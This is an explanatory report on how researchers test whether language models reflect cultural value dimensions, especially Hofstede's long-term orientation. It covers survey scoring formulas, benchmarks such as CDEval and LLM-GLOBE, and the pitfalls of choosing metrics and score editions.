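# Whether language models reflect cultural value dimensions such as long-term orientation

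## National value dimensions and what it means for a model to reflect them

Long-term orientation is one of several scales that cross-cultural psychologists use to compare countries' values. Societies at the long-term end prize thrift, persistence and adaptation for the sake of later rewards, while those at the short-term end give more weight to tradition, national pride and present social obligations. Researchers have given the surveys behind such scales to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out whether the models' answers differ from country to country as people's do.

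Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to spend her year-end bonus on an evening course or on the big family gathering her parents expect her to host. An adviser with a long-term orientation would probably recommend the course, while one with a short-term orientation would say that the family comes first and the course can wait. Neither answer is wrong. *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) contains 485 roughly similar questions, which GPT-4 drafted and research students checked. One asks whether lasting job satisfaction and good working conditions matter more than immediate perks and social recognition.

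People in Cairo, Osaka and São Paulo use the same few models. If a model recommends the course to everyone, some users get advice that their neighbours would find cold, with no sign that it involves a value judgement. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) points to growing evidence that the values in model outputs can influence users' beliefs. Whether a model should answer differently by country is a separate question. Answers that vary with the user's language may fit local values better, but they are less consistent, and many people disagree with their compatriots.

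### How surveys become country scores

The dimensions came from a survey of IBM staff. In the 1970s, the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede had more than 100,000 questionnaires from employees of IBM subsidiaries in 40 countries. He recounts in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* that he first struggled to analyse them person by person, and that the data made much more sense once he compared each country's average answers.

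Researchers next look for questions whose country averages are correlated. If countries that rate one thing as important also tend to rate another as important, the two questions probably measure the same difference between societies. A statistical method called factor analysis sorts the questions in a long questionnaire into a few such groups, and each group becomes a dimension. The Culture Factor, a firm that publishes a current set of Hofstede scores, describes the usual procedure in its *Frequently asked questions*. Researchers write and translate a questionnaire, run it in at least 20 or so countries, extract the dimensions and put the scores on a common scale.

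The questions behind each value dimension correlate across countries, but Hofstede warns that they usually do not correlate across individuals, and may even correlate in the opposite direction. A researcher who tells a chatbot to answer as "a Japanese person" and then checks the reply against Japan's score is therefore comparing one simulated person's answer with a national average.

Hofstede's current questionnaire, the Values Survey Module (VSM), has 24 scored questions, four to a dimension. Individualism shows how the arithmetic works. Respondents say how important four things would be in an ideal job, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance): time for personal life, security of employment, interesting work, and a job that family and friends respect. With *m* for a country's average answer, the formula is

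$$\text{Individualism} = 35\,(m_{\text{security}} - m_{\text{time}}) + 35\,(m_{\text{respect}} - m_{\text{interest}}) + C$$

Low numbers mean high importance, so the score rises when people rate their own time and interesting work as more important than security and their family's respect. For example, a hypothetical country might average 2.0 for security, 1.6 for time, 2.5 for respect and 1.9 for interest. The two brackets are then 0.4 and 0.6, and the score is 35 + *C*. A country that rated all four things equally would score *C*, so the two countries differ by 35 points whatever the value of *C*.

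The constant *C*, which shifts every country's score by the same amount to bring the scores into a range of about 0 to 100, is unpublished, so a single score carries very little information without other countries' scores for comparison. *The 6D model of national culture*, the guide on Hofstede's website, says that the numbers "do not really 'mean' anything" and that what matters is the worldwide pattern. Hofstede (2013), in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, adds that surveys of new groups cannot be expected to reproduce his published scores but usually do reproduce the differences. However, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, found only weak agreement for three scales of the latest VSM.

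The model now has six dimensions. The example answers below are shortened from CDEval.

| Dimension | What it compares | High pole | Low pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | How far the less powerful accept and expect unequal power | Defer to the team leader | Argue your own view |
| Individualism vs. collectivism | Whether people look after themselves or belong to tight groups | Grade each pupil separately | Grade the class as a whole |
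| Uncertainty avoidance | Discomfort with the unknown and ambiguous | Fix the itinerary in advance | Leave travel plans open |
| Achievement and success (formerly masculinity vs. femininity) | Competition and material success against care and quality of life | Aim for status and earning power | Aim for good relationships and balance |
| Long-term vs. short-term orientation | Preparing for future rewards against honouring past and present commitments | Prefer lasting job satisfaction | Prefer perks and recognition now |
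| Indulgence vs. restraint | How freely people may enjoy life | Welcome recreation | Curb recreation that seems excessive |

Two other projects supply country data for tests of language models. The World Values Survey polls adults in more than 100 societies on topics including religion, work, politics and family. GLOBE surveyed middle managers in food processing, finance and telecoms in 62 societies, and its nine dimensions include future orientation, which is related to long-term orientation. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), which gave models GLOBE's questionnaire, defines future orientation as how much people value delayed gratification and planning over short-term gains.

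### Asking a model about a country

The more direct method is cultural prompting, in which researchers tell the model to answer as a person from a named country. A typical prompt in *LLMs and Cultural Values* first tells the model not to repeat that it is an AI. The model is then told to "Reply from the perspective of an American person" and to rate the importance of moderation with a number from 1 to 5. The researcher then replaces "American" with another nationality and keeps the rest of the prompt the same.

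The alternative is to write the question in the country's language without naming the country. This assumes that Japanese text carries the values of the people who write it, so a question in Japanese should bring those values out. One problem is that many languages are spoken in more than one country. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) had to use English to represent the United States and Arabic to represent a whole region. Translation can also change a question's meaning. The World Values Survey asks about "casual sex" in English, frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships in German, and sex outside a formal or marital relationship in Arabic. A model could answer those three questions differently without any difference in values.

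*LLMs and Cultural Values* tested 10 models on 63 survey questions in 11 languages. Naming a country in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to those of its people than switching to its language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in English.

How the prompt mentions the country also matters. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tried three approaches on 101 World Values Survey questions: telling the model that the user is from the country, asking it to answer as a person from the country, and asking it to predict what such a person would say. They compared the results with each model's answer to the same question asked in English without a country prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured how far the country prompt moved the answer and how much closer it brought the answer to those of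 the country's real respondents.

How far a model's answers move can differ a great deal from how much closer they get to human answers. Under the prediction wording, GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.261 on average and ended up 0.073 closer to the human answers. When Qwen3-235B was told only where the user came from, its answers moved by 0.169 and ended up 0.007 further away. If researchers reported only that the answers changed, they would count both results as cultural adaptation.

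### Four senses of "reflect"

The example of the woman with the bonus helps separate the different things people might mean by saying that a model reflects long-term orientation.

She might ask her question without naming a country or perspective. The pole the model favours over many such questions is its default lean. This lean can be hard to measure because a model with no instructions may answer either as a human or as a machine. When *LLMs and Cultural Values* asked GPT-4 how important leisure is in its life, it sometimes answered 1 (very important) and sometimes answered 4 (not at all important), with the explanation that an AI needs no leisure.

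Country tracking is the degree to which a model's answers for different countries rise and fall with the country scores. To test it, a researcher has to ask the model the woman's question once for each country, because a good fit for a single country cannot show whether the answers and scores vary together.

To test recognition, the researcher shows the model both replies, describes one pole and asks which reply expresses that pole. To test steerability, the researcher tells the model to give advice that reflects a stated pole, even if it would otherwise recommend something else, and checks whether it does.

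Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, measured default behaviour, recognition and steerability separately on CDEval's questions. A question counts as recognised or steerable only if the model gets it right for both poles, averaged over both orders of the options. A model that always picks the long-term reply therefore fails, although it would look perfect if only the long-term pole were tested. The three measures can give different results for the same model. A model can lean heavily towards one pole by default and still follow either on request, and some of the models that Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned could identify the reply that matched the requested pole but did not choose it when told to.

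Country tracking also depends on what the model learned in training, because a prompt such as "answer as an Egyptian" does not specify which pole Egyptians favour. The model has to supply that information and then act on it, and it could fail at either step. A model that tracks countries well when prompted with their names might still lean towards one pole by default, recommending the evening course to every user who mentions no country.

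### Average error and correlation

Researchers score the answers a model gives for different countries in two main ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions. The example below gives three invented countries' published scores on one dimension and the scores two invented models produce when prompted to answer for each country.

| | Published score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 40 | 52 | 75 |
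| Borea | 50 | 46 | 85 |
| Corvia | 60 | 52 | 95 |
| **Average error** | | **8** | **35** |
| **Correlation** | | **0** | **1** |

Model A's errors are fairly small, at 12, 4 and 8 points on a scale of 100, an average of 8. But it gives Arden and Corvia, the two extremes, the same score and puts Borea below both. The correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two lists rise and fall together, is exactly 0. A program that printed 50 for every country would have had a smaller average error, about 6.7. Model B is 35 points too high for every country, but it gets the order and spacing right.

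Model B tracks country differences much better. Its 35 points might even be an artefact, since the level of a VSM score depends on the unpublished constant. Masoud and colleagues chose a rank correlation partly for this reason. Their measure, Kendall's tau, compares the number of country pairs in the right order with the number in the wrong order. It is coarse with only three regions (the United States, China and the Arab countries). GPT-4, answering as a person from each, scored 0.33 on individualism, which means it put two pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order. A random ordering of three regions would get a perfect score one time in six.

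Correlation also has limits, because it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are or how high they are overall. Scores of 50, 51 and 52 would also give a correlation of 1, though no user would notice differences that small. And if Model B's scores were the percentage of questions on which it gave long-term advice, people in Arden would get that advice three times out of four, which is a poor fit for a country that leans short-term. The level of the scores therefore matters for advice if the test gives it a meaning, as a two-option test such as CDEval does.

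It is harder to say what percentage of long-term answers should correspond to a country's score. Wang and colleagues treat a country score of 77 as equivalent to picking the long-term option 77% of the time. They convert the distance between model and country across all six dimensions into a similarity score, which was 0.78 for GPT-3.5, tested in English, and the United States. Neither scale guarantees this equivalence, and a model can be close to one country while giving the same answers for every country.

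Average error is still used as a measure. *PLURAL* (2026) reports that training a model on its survey-based dataset cut the average error against countries' GLOBE profiles by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). But a model can reduce this error by shifting the general level of its scores as well as by distinguishing Japan from India. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts that improve the average over all countries still fail for some of them, so evaluations also need results for each country.

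Hofstede's rules for human surveys also make the Values Survey Module (VSM) much better suited to testing country tracking than to finding a default lean. He insisted on matched samples, meaning respondents who are alike in every measurable respect except nationality, and criticised two researchers for comparing the scores of Arab students at one university with those of IBM's Arab employees. The user guidance in *Values Survey Module* likewise rules out one-country studies with no matched sample for comparison. By that standard, it makes little sense to compare a model's VSM score with Japan's when the prompt names no country. Prompting the same model as a person from each of eleven countries gives samples that are about as well matched as possible, because only the named country differs.

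## What long-term orientation is and how countries are scored on it

Long-term orientation came from a survey of students in 23 countries, not from Hofstede's IBM survey, which produced four other dimensions. The psychologist Michael Harris Bond organised the student survey in the 1980s, using a questionnaire of Chinese origin. Several versions of the dimension have followed, and they do not all put the same values at each pole. The same answers from a model can therefore look accurate or inaccurate depending on which version a researcher compares them with.

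### The Chinese Value Survey

Bond and his collaborators, who published as the Chinese Culture Connection in 1987, took their questions from Chinese scholars and surveyed 50 men and 50 women in each country. Factor analysis of the country averages gave four dimensions. Three resembled dimensions Hofstede had already found at IBM, and the fourth was new. *Hofstede's Fifth Dimension* (Minkov and Hofstede, 2012) lists the values that define the new dimension, with their loadings. A loading runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a value's country averages follow the dimension.

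| Long-term pole | Loading | Short-term pole | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.76 | Personal steadiness and stability | −0.76 |
| Ordering relationships by status | 0.64 | Protecting one's "face" | −0.72 |
| Thrift | 0.63 | Respect for tradition | −0.62 |
| Having a sense of shame | 0.61 | Returning greetings, favours and gifts | −0.58 |

Bond named the dimension "Confucian work dynamism" because most of these values appear in the teachings of Confucius. Hofstede and Bond connected it with economic growth in *The Confucius Connection* (1988), and Hofstede thought this correlation was reason enough to add it to his model as a fifth dimension in 1991. He renamed it "long-term orientation". Hofstede (2006) points out in *What did GLOBE really measure* that respondents in at most six of the 23 countries would have heard of Confucius.

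The new name, long-term versus short-term orientation, made time the central idea. Thrift and persistence fit the long-term pole well, since both involve giving something up now for a later result. Respect for tradition fits the short-term pole. But it is hard to see what a sense of shame has to do with the future, or why returning a favour should count as short-term.

### Rebuilding the dimension from the World Values Survey

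Twenty-three countries is a small base for a worldwide scale, so Minkov and Hofstede tried to reproduce the dimension with the World Values Survey's nationally representative samples. They picked ten questions that seemed close to the original values and ran a factor analysis on the results for 38 countries, mostly from 1998 and 1999.

They had predicted one factor but found two. The first looked like long-term orientation. At one end were thrift and perseverance, measured by the percentage of people who chose each as an especially important quality for children to learn. At the other end were service to others, national pride, religious faith, wanting to make one's parents proud, and the belief that parents should put their children's interests first. The second factor, which they interpreted as family cohesion, combined disapproval of divorce with the belief that people must always love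 their parents.

In these data, countries where more people endorse parents' sacrifice for a child's future tend to be more short-term oriented. This is surprising, and someone writing test questions from the definition alone could easily treat such sacrifice as the long-term choice.

The new scores correlate with the student scores at 0.81, above the threshold of 0.70 that Minkov and Hofstede had set in advance. However, only 13 countries had both scores, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.47 to 0.94. The new scores also correlate with measures from outside the surveys, at 0.59 with growth in income per head from 1970 to 2007 (29 countries) and at 0.76 with eighth-grade mathematics results in 2007 (13 countries). They are almost unrelated to how rich a country was in 1998.

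South Korea, Japan and China scored highest on long-term orientation, and Egypt scored lowest. Albania, Montenegro and Bosnia also scored well above the United States and Sweden, so a specifically Confucian explanation for high scores is hard to defend.

### The 2013 formula

The current VSM's four questions on this dimension correspond to the four World Values Survey questions that loaded highest on Minkov and Hofstede's first factor. The wording below is from Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013).

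| No. | Question | An answer of 1 | An answer of 5 | Pole of a low number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Importance in private life of "doing a service to a friend" | Of utmost importance | Of very little or no importance | Short-term |
| 14 | Importance in private life of "thrift (not spending more than needed)" | Of utmost importance | Of very little or no importance | Long-term |
| 19 | "How proud are you to be a citizen of your country?" | Very proud | Not proud at all | Short-term |
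| 22 | "Persistent efforts are the surest way to results" | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Long-term |

With *m* again standing for a country's average answer, the formula in the VSM manual is

$$\text{LTO} = 40\,(m_{13} - m_{14}) + 25\,(m_{19} - m_{22}) + C$$

The score goes up when people care more about thrift than about doing favours for friends, and when they believe in persistence more strongly than they take pride in their country. Suppose a country averages 2.2 on service, 2.4 on thrift, 1.5 on pride and 1.9 on persistence. The first bracket is −0.2 and contributes −8 points. The second is −0.4 and contributes −10, so the score is *C* − 18. If national pride then weakens, so that its average rises from 1.5 to 3.0 while the others stay the same, the second bracket becomes 1.1 and contributes 27.5 points. The score is now *C* + 19.5, which is 37.5 points closer to the long-term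 pole, although people's answers on thrift and persistence have not changed.

A model's answer to the pride question can therefore greatly affect its score, whatever the model would recommend about saving. None of the four questions asks anyone to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so it is unclear how closely the score relates to that kind of patience.

The formula can also exaggerate small differences between a model's answers. The average answer of a few hundred people can differ by a fraction of a point, but a model that gives the same whole number every time can only differ by whole points. A one-point difference on thrift or service changes the score by 40 points, and one on pride or persistence changes it by 25. If a model answers 2 on thrift as a Japanese person and 3 as an American, that alone puts the two countries 40 points apart. The formula allows scores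 from 260 points below *C* to 260 points above it, while most published scores lie between 0 and 100.

It is also unclear whether the four questions form a consistent scale. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to a scale's questions rise and fall together. The customary minimum is 0.70. The seven World Values Survey questions most typical of Minkov and Hofstede's factor have an alpha of 0.88. But Gerlach and Eriksson, who surveyed 22,863 people in 57 countries, found country-level alphas of 0.04, 0.31 and −0.71 for the VSM's individualism, indulgence and power distance scales. They did not test the long-term orientation scale, which may be more consistent. They also note that the published country scores do not come from the revised versions of the VSM, so a researcher who gives a model the 2013 questions and compares the result with a published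 score is comparing answers to two different questionnaires.

Geert Hofstede BV's *VSM 2013* page offers translations by volunteers "without quality control". When a model is tested in another language, a small shift in the meaning of "thrift" or "proud" could therefore change its score for reasons unrelated to the country.

### Are the poles really opposites?

The management scholar Tony Fang argued in *A Critique of Hofstede's Fifth National Culture Dimension* (2003) that the values at both ends of the dimension belong to the same Confucian tradition, which treats them as complementary rather than opposed, like yin and yang. He considered it a misunderstanding of Chinese thought to label half of them positive and future-oriented and the other half negative. He also argued that many of the survey's items overlap so much in Chinese that they are redundant.

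Minkov and Hofstede reply mainly to the point about overlap. They say Fang relied on the meanings of the Chinese words and cited no data on whether Chinese people's answers to the items correlate. In any case, the dimension, like Hofstede's others, is based on how country averages correlate, not on how individuals' answers do.

This seems a good defence of the country scale. Thrift and service to others were also at opposite ends in the World Values Survey data, which came from different questions and much more representative samples. But this doesn't show that the poles are opposites for an individual. Many people are both careful with money and generous to their friends. The woman with the bonus from the previous section has to choose between the course and the family gathering only because she has one bonus.

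Models answer as individuals, so Fang's objection still matters for them. A model that answers 1 to all four VSM questions values thrift and doing favours highly, is very proud of its country and strongly believes in persistence. Both brackets are then zero, so it scores *C*. A model that cares about none of these things and answers 5 throughout also scores *C*, as does one that always picks the middle option. The formula therefore gives the same score to a model that endorses both poles and one that endorses neither. Two-option questions, such as CDEval's, have a related problem because they make the model choose between values it might otherwise combine.

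Other critics objected to the name, including Ashkanasy and colleagues (2004), who questioned whether the dimension is about time at all in a chapter on GLOBE's future orientation. Minkov and Hofstede answered that "naming dimensions is a form of art, not exactly science" and kept the name, partly because it had been used for 20 years. They conceded that no existing theory fully explains why thrift and persistence fall at one end of the dimension and personal stability, tradition and a willingness to help at the other.

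In *A Reconsideration of Hofstede's Fifth Dimension* (2018), Minkov, Bond and colleagues write that long-term orientation "lacks theoretical coherence", although Bond had organised the original student survey. They propose replacing it with flexibility versus monumentalism, which they measured using answers from nearly 53,000 people in 54 countries. People in monumentalist societies tend to think highly of themselves, feel that they are the same person in every situation and readily help others. The name compares the self to a monument, proud and stable. People in flexible societies are more modest about themselves and adapt more to circumstances.

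East Asia is still at one end of the new index, with Africa and Latin America at the other, and Minkov and colleagues report that it predicts educational achievement better than long-term orientation does. But the new index emphasizes how people see themselves, where the older one emphasized saving and effort. A scenario about pension contributions could therefore be a fair test of the older definition and almost irrelevant to the new one.

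### One model, four sets of scores

Researchers can choose from several sets of country scores for long-term orientation. The 2001 edition of Hofstede's *Culture's Consequences* uses the student survey. The 2010 edition of *Cultures and Organizations*, by Hofstede, his son Gert Jan Hofstede and Minkov, uses World Values Survey data for 93 countries. Minkov and Hofstede's 38-country analysis has its own 0–100 scale. In October 2023, The Culture Factor replaced the scores on its website with scores based on a 56-country survey from 2015 and 2016 and follow-up studies that extended the list to 102 countries.

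The last two columns of the table show how much the choice of edition matters. They compare each edition with the same three scores from an invented model: 30 when it answers as an American, 95 as a Chinese person and 85 as a Japanese person.

| Edition | United States | China | Japan | Model's average error | Country pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Culture's Consequences*, 2001 | 29 | 118 | 80 | 9.7 | 3 of 3 |
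| *Cultures and Organizations*, 2010 | 26 | 87 | 88 | 5.0 | 2 of 3 |
| Minkov and Hofstede, 2012 | 39 | 91 | 99 | 9.0 | 2 of 3 |
| The Culture Factor, from October 2023 | 50 | 77 | 100 | 17.7 | 2 of 3 |

(China's 118 is above the top of the scale because Bond added China after the other countries.)

The model's average error is smallest against the 2010 scores and more than three times as large against the 2023 scores. But Japan scores one point above China in the 2010 edition, so the model ranks the two in the wrong order. The model's ranking matches only the 2001 edition's. Kendall's tau, the rank correlation that Masoud and colleagues used, would be 1 for that edition and 0.33 for the others.

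The distances between countries change even more from edition to edition than their order does. China scores 89 points above the United States in the 2001 edition and 27 points above it in the 2023 edition. The 37.5 points from the pride example would be less than half of the first gap and more than all of the second. A model that places the two countries 27 points apart matches the 2023 gap exactly but understates the 2001 gap by 62 points.

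American culture probably didn't change enough to move the country's score from 26 to 50. The *Values Survey Module* page compares dimension scores to climate data and advises researchers to treat culture as changing only from generation to generation. Different questions and samples are a more plausible explanation. The 2023 update probably uses the same survey that produced flexibility versus monumentalism, since Minkov guided both and they cover nearly the same countries. If so, the website's current "long-term orientation" scores may have less to do with thrift than the older ones did.

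The order of less familiar countries can reverse from one list to another. The Culture Factor's *Country Comparison tool* still lists the pre-update scores, with Sweden at 53 and Tanzania at 34. In Minkov and Hofstede's 38-country list, Sweden has 37 and Tanzania 58. A model that ranked Sweden above Tanzania would therefore match only the tool's order.

*New Developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* discusses three major sources of country scores associated with Hofstede's name, so a paper that cites only "Hofstede's scores" doesn't tell readers which set it used. Even a careful researcher could use the wrong set by accident. The Culture Factor reports that a technical error caused its website to show an older version during the first week of March 2025. The simplest safeguard is to state the edition and repeat the comparison with at least one other. A model that matches country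 scores well in only one edition provides weak evidence that it has learned anything about the countries.

### GLOBE's future orientation

Some tests of models instead use GLOBE's future orientation, which, judging by its description, is very close to long-term orientation. According to Tallinn University's *Future Orientation* page, people in high-scoring societies tend to save for the future and work for long-term success, while those in low-scoring societies prefer to spend now and be gratified as soon as possible. GLOBE's researchers started from Hofstede's dimensions, and future orientation was their version of his fifth dimension.

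But the VSM mostly asks people about themselves, while GLOBE asked managers about their society. One GLOBE question asks, on a seven-point scale, whether the accepted norm in the society is to plan for the future or to accept the status quo. A matching question asks what the norm should be. GLOBE calls the "as is" answers practices and the "should be" answers values, and gives every country a separate score for each. The regional averages below are from Bakacsi (2014), in *Changing Cultures in the Mirror of GLOBE Research*.

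| Region | Practices ("as is") | Values ("should be") |
|---|---|---|
| Germanic Europe | 4.40 | 5.01 |
| Nordic Europe | 4.36 | 4.77 |
| Confucian Asia | 4.26 | 5.39 |
| Anglo countries | 4.09 | 5.35 |
| Southern Asia | 3.99 | 5.86 |
| Arab countries | 3.58 | 5.83 |
| Latin America | 3.54 | 5.75 |
| Eastern Europe | 3.37 | 5.37 |

Managers in every region wanted more planning than they saw, but Nordic managers wanted the least, despite seeing nearly the most. Across countries, practices (the planning managers see) and values (the planning they want) correlate at −0.41. Hofstede thinks managers cannot really compare their society with others, so their descriptions of it are mostly complaints that it falls short of their ideals. A simpler explanation is that people want planning more when they see little of it. Either way, a researcher who asks a model to answer as a Swede and then as a Mexican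 needs to decide which set of scores to use, because the two sets rank their regions in opposite order.

Neither of GLOBE's future orientation scores, for practices or for values, is a good substitute for long-term orientation. Hofstede reanalysed GLOBE's 18 sets of country scores (nine dimensions, each with practices and values) and found that they form five broader factors. Both future orientation scores belong to a factor that correlates at 0.75 with national wealth. Long-term orientation correlates significantly with only one of the other factors, at −0.58 across 30 countries. That factor combines the wish for closer in-groups with the wish for more emphasis on performance. Hofstede concluded that people in short-term societies have neither more nor less future orientation in GLOBE's sense.

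Hofstede was defending his own model against a rival, but others have reached a similar conclusion. Venaik, Zhu and Brewer (2013), in *Looking into the future*, compared the measures with each other and with World Values Survey data. They argue that long-term orientation contrasts the past with the future (tradition versus thrift), while GLOBE's practices contrast the present with the future. GLOBE's values, in their view, measure how much planning people would like. They warn researchers not to treat the three measures as interchangeable. That warning seems to have been needed, since *What matters for the future*, a later comparison using data on 7,065 firms in 49 countries, says that empirical researchers take for granted that GLOBE's practices and Hofstede's dimension are equivalent.

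The measures can differ widely on the same region. Eastern Europe has the lowest score of all GLOBE's regions for future-oriented practices, yet several of its countries are in the upper half of Minkov and Hofstede's list. A model that described Albanians as thrifty and persistent, but their society as one that does little planning, would fit both sets of data.

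## Which pole models favour when no country is named

When a prompt names no country, most of the models researchers have tested lean towards the long-term pole. Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024. In one format, American models leaned towards the short-term pole instead. It is much less clear whether the lean amounts to a value or has anything to do with culture.

### CDEval's two-option questions

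Wang and colleagues built CDEval because they thought Hofstede's 24 survey questions were too few for comparing models. They gave GPT-4 a description of one dimension and an everyday domain, such as family or work, and asked for questions with two possible answers, one for each pole. They then added some of the results to the prompt as examples and asked again, to get more variety. Students checked the results for realistic questions and clearly different answers. The final set has 2,953 questions in seven domains, including the 485 on long-term orientation.

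Models sometimes change their answer when the two options swap places, so the test puts every question in six forms. There are three wordings, each with the options in both orders. One wording asks the model to reply with A or B, another asks it to repeat its chosen option exactly, and the third asks whether it prefers one option over the other, yes or no. The score for a question, its "orientation likelihood", is

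$$P(\text{long-term}) = \sum_{t=1}^{6} w_t \times \frac{\text{long-term answers to form } t}{\text{times the model answered form } t}$$

The weights *w* add up to 1. The more often a model changed its choice when the options were swapped, the less weight that wording gets. GPT-4's weights are 0.714 for A or B, 0.147 for repeating and 0.139 for yes or no, each split equally between the two option orders. Suppose GPT-4 picks the long-term option in both orders of the A-or-B wording, in one order of the repeating wording and in neither order of the yes-or-no wording. The question scores 0.714 + 0.074 + 0, or about 0.79. A reply with no clear preference counts as 0.5. A model's score for the dimension is its average over the questions, so 0.5 means it favours neither pole.

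Wang and colleagues tested 17 models in November 2023, all now long out of date. Most leaned towards the long-term pole. Alibaba's Qwen-14B scored about 0.8 and Meta's Llama2-7B about 0.6. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored in between, and their scores followed a similar pattern across the domains.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Education | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Work | 0.81 | 0.76 |
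| Wellness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Family | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Lifestyle | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Arts | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| **Average** | **0.77** | **0.75** |

The arts may score low because tradition, which belongs to the short-term pole, is probably more appealing in a question about art than in one about research.

The difference between Qwen-14B and Llama2-7B is harder to interpret because the wordings are weighted differently for each model. Qwen-14B's score comes almost entirely from the A-or-B wording (a weight of 0.999), while more than half of Llama2-7B's comes from the repeating wording. The different wordings could therefore account for some of the gap between the scores.

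When Wang and colleagues ran the questions through Google Translate and gave them to GPT-3.5, its long-term lean also varied by language. It was strongest in German, weaker in Chinese and weakest in English. Chinese should have come first if each language brought out its speakers' values, since the country scores they used are 77 for China, 57 for Germany and 50 for the United States. Machine translation may also have made some options more or less attractive. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports initial evidence that DeepSeek-R1, a newer model that writes out its reasoning before answering, also expresses different cultural values in English, Chinese and Hindi.

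### Survey ratings and open writing

*LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared four American models (Claude, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) with four Chinese ones (GLM-4, Ernie 3.5, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-14B). It used GLOBE's dimensions, so its results concern future orientation.

In the closed part of the test, the models rated the 75 statements in GLOBE's survey from 1 to 7. A sentence before each statement gave the model a job, such as middle manager at a certain kind of company. There were 163 kinds of company and three levels of seniority, so each statement had 489 versions. In the open part, the model had to make a decision in a short scenario and explain it in under 100 words. People wrote ten of the 100 scenarios for each dimension, and GPT-4 wrote the other 90.

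Four models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-72B) then scored the written answers from 1 to 7. To combine the four scores, Karinshak and colleagues had human judges rate 216 answers. They used 144 of these answers to fit a formula that predicts the human rating from the four scores and the language of the answer. On the other 72, the formula's predictions differed from the human ratings by 0.64 points on average.

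| Future orientation (4 is neutral) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Models, closed ratings | 2.82 | 4.06 |
| Models, open writing | 6.20 | 5.54 |
| People, GLOBE survey | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The Chinese models look more future-oriented than the American models in the closed ratings, but less so in writing. The American models' scores cross the neutral point between the two formats.

Karinshak and colleagues trust the models' written answers more than their ratings. They suspect that some models favour one part of a rating scale regardless of the question, since GLM-4 gave higher ratings than the other Chinese models on all nine dimensions. GLM-4 scored 5.10 on future orientation and Qwen-14B scored 2.48, so the Chinese average of 4.06 represents neither well. In their written answers, all eight models scored between 4.97 and 6.58.

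A simpler explanation for the American models' low ratings may be that nobody reversed the scale. In the sample statement that Karinshak and colleagues print, 1 means "strongly agree" and 7 means "strongly disagree", and they write that the ratings needed no further scoring. A model that strongly agreed that its company plans ahead would then get the lowest possible score for future orientation. If all the future orientation statements worked this way and nobody reversed the numbers, the correct scores would be about 5.2 for the American models and 3.9 for the Chinese ones. The American models would then score higher in both formats, as Americans do in GLOBE's survey. This is a guess, but it is another reason not to rely on the closed ratings.

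The written answers are weak evidence about differences between the two countries' models. The fitted formula gives almost all the weight to the two American jurors, GPT-4 (0.619) and Claude (0.433), and practically none to the Chinese jurors. It also subtracts 0.372 points from every answer in Chinese, which accounts for more than half of the 0.66-point gap between the two groups. That correction may well be right, because it comes from human ratings, but the formula is based on only about 16 answers per dimension. Both groups would lean the same way without the subtraction, since both score far above the neutral point and removing it would raise the Chinese models' scores further.

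### Newer models

Dierking and colleagues (2026) measured their models' defaults on CDEval before fine-tuning them. They instructed the models not to assume a nationality and to answer from the perspective they would normally take. Llama-3.1's default was on the long-term side.

In the same study, Dierking and colleagues describe the untrained Llama-3.1 as balanced on average, but their method of averaging would give that result however strongly the model leaned. For each dimension, they trained one copy of the model towards each pole and measured how often each copy chose its own target pole. If the untrained model picks the long-term option 80% of the time, the long-term copy starts at 80% and the short-term copy at 20%, which average to 50%.

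After three passes through training questions that marked the short-term option as correct, Llama-3.1 reversed its long-term lean and picked the short-term option on practically every new question. Dierking and colleagues then further trained twelve copies of the model, which had each learned a default, solely to recognise which answer expresses which pole. Ten copies kept their default on at least 92% of questions, but the copy trained to favour short-term answers kept its default on only 35%. In a separate experiment, the model still favoured long-term answers after training with a weak reward for short-term ones.

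Both results suggest that the long-term lean tends to persist or return, but each comes from a single training run. The researchers also compared only the probabilities that the model gave to the two permitted answers, but in these cases those answers together made up at most about a fifth of the total probability, so the model would usually have written something else.

In *Cultural Adaptability of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Gao, Shimizu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on a Japanese workplace scenario that set short-term gains against long-term investment. They used software to classify the sentiment of each response as positive or negative. The results can't show which pole the models favoured, because the coding table treats positive responses as long-term while the discussion treats negative ones as long-term. The scenario also implies a country,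 so even consistent coding would not show a default lean.

### From choosing the option to holding the value

If a person picked the long-term option in three out of four questions, we would probably conclude that she values the future, because we would expect her to choose similarly elsewhere. We have to test whether the same expectation holds for a model.

A model's lean towards one pole can be much more general than a habit of answering certain questions in a certain way. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1 to favour particular poles, leaving all questions about work and family out of the training. The copies still chose their trained pole on 99% of those questions. They also favoured it when answering in their own words, averaging 6.1 on a seven-point scale on which 4 is balanced. But the researchers trained these leans deliberately, across all six dimensions, and an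 ordinary model's lean may be less general.

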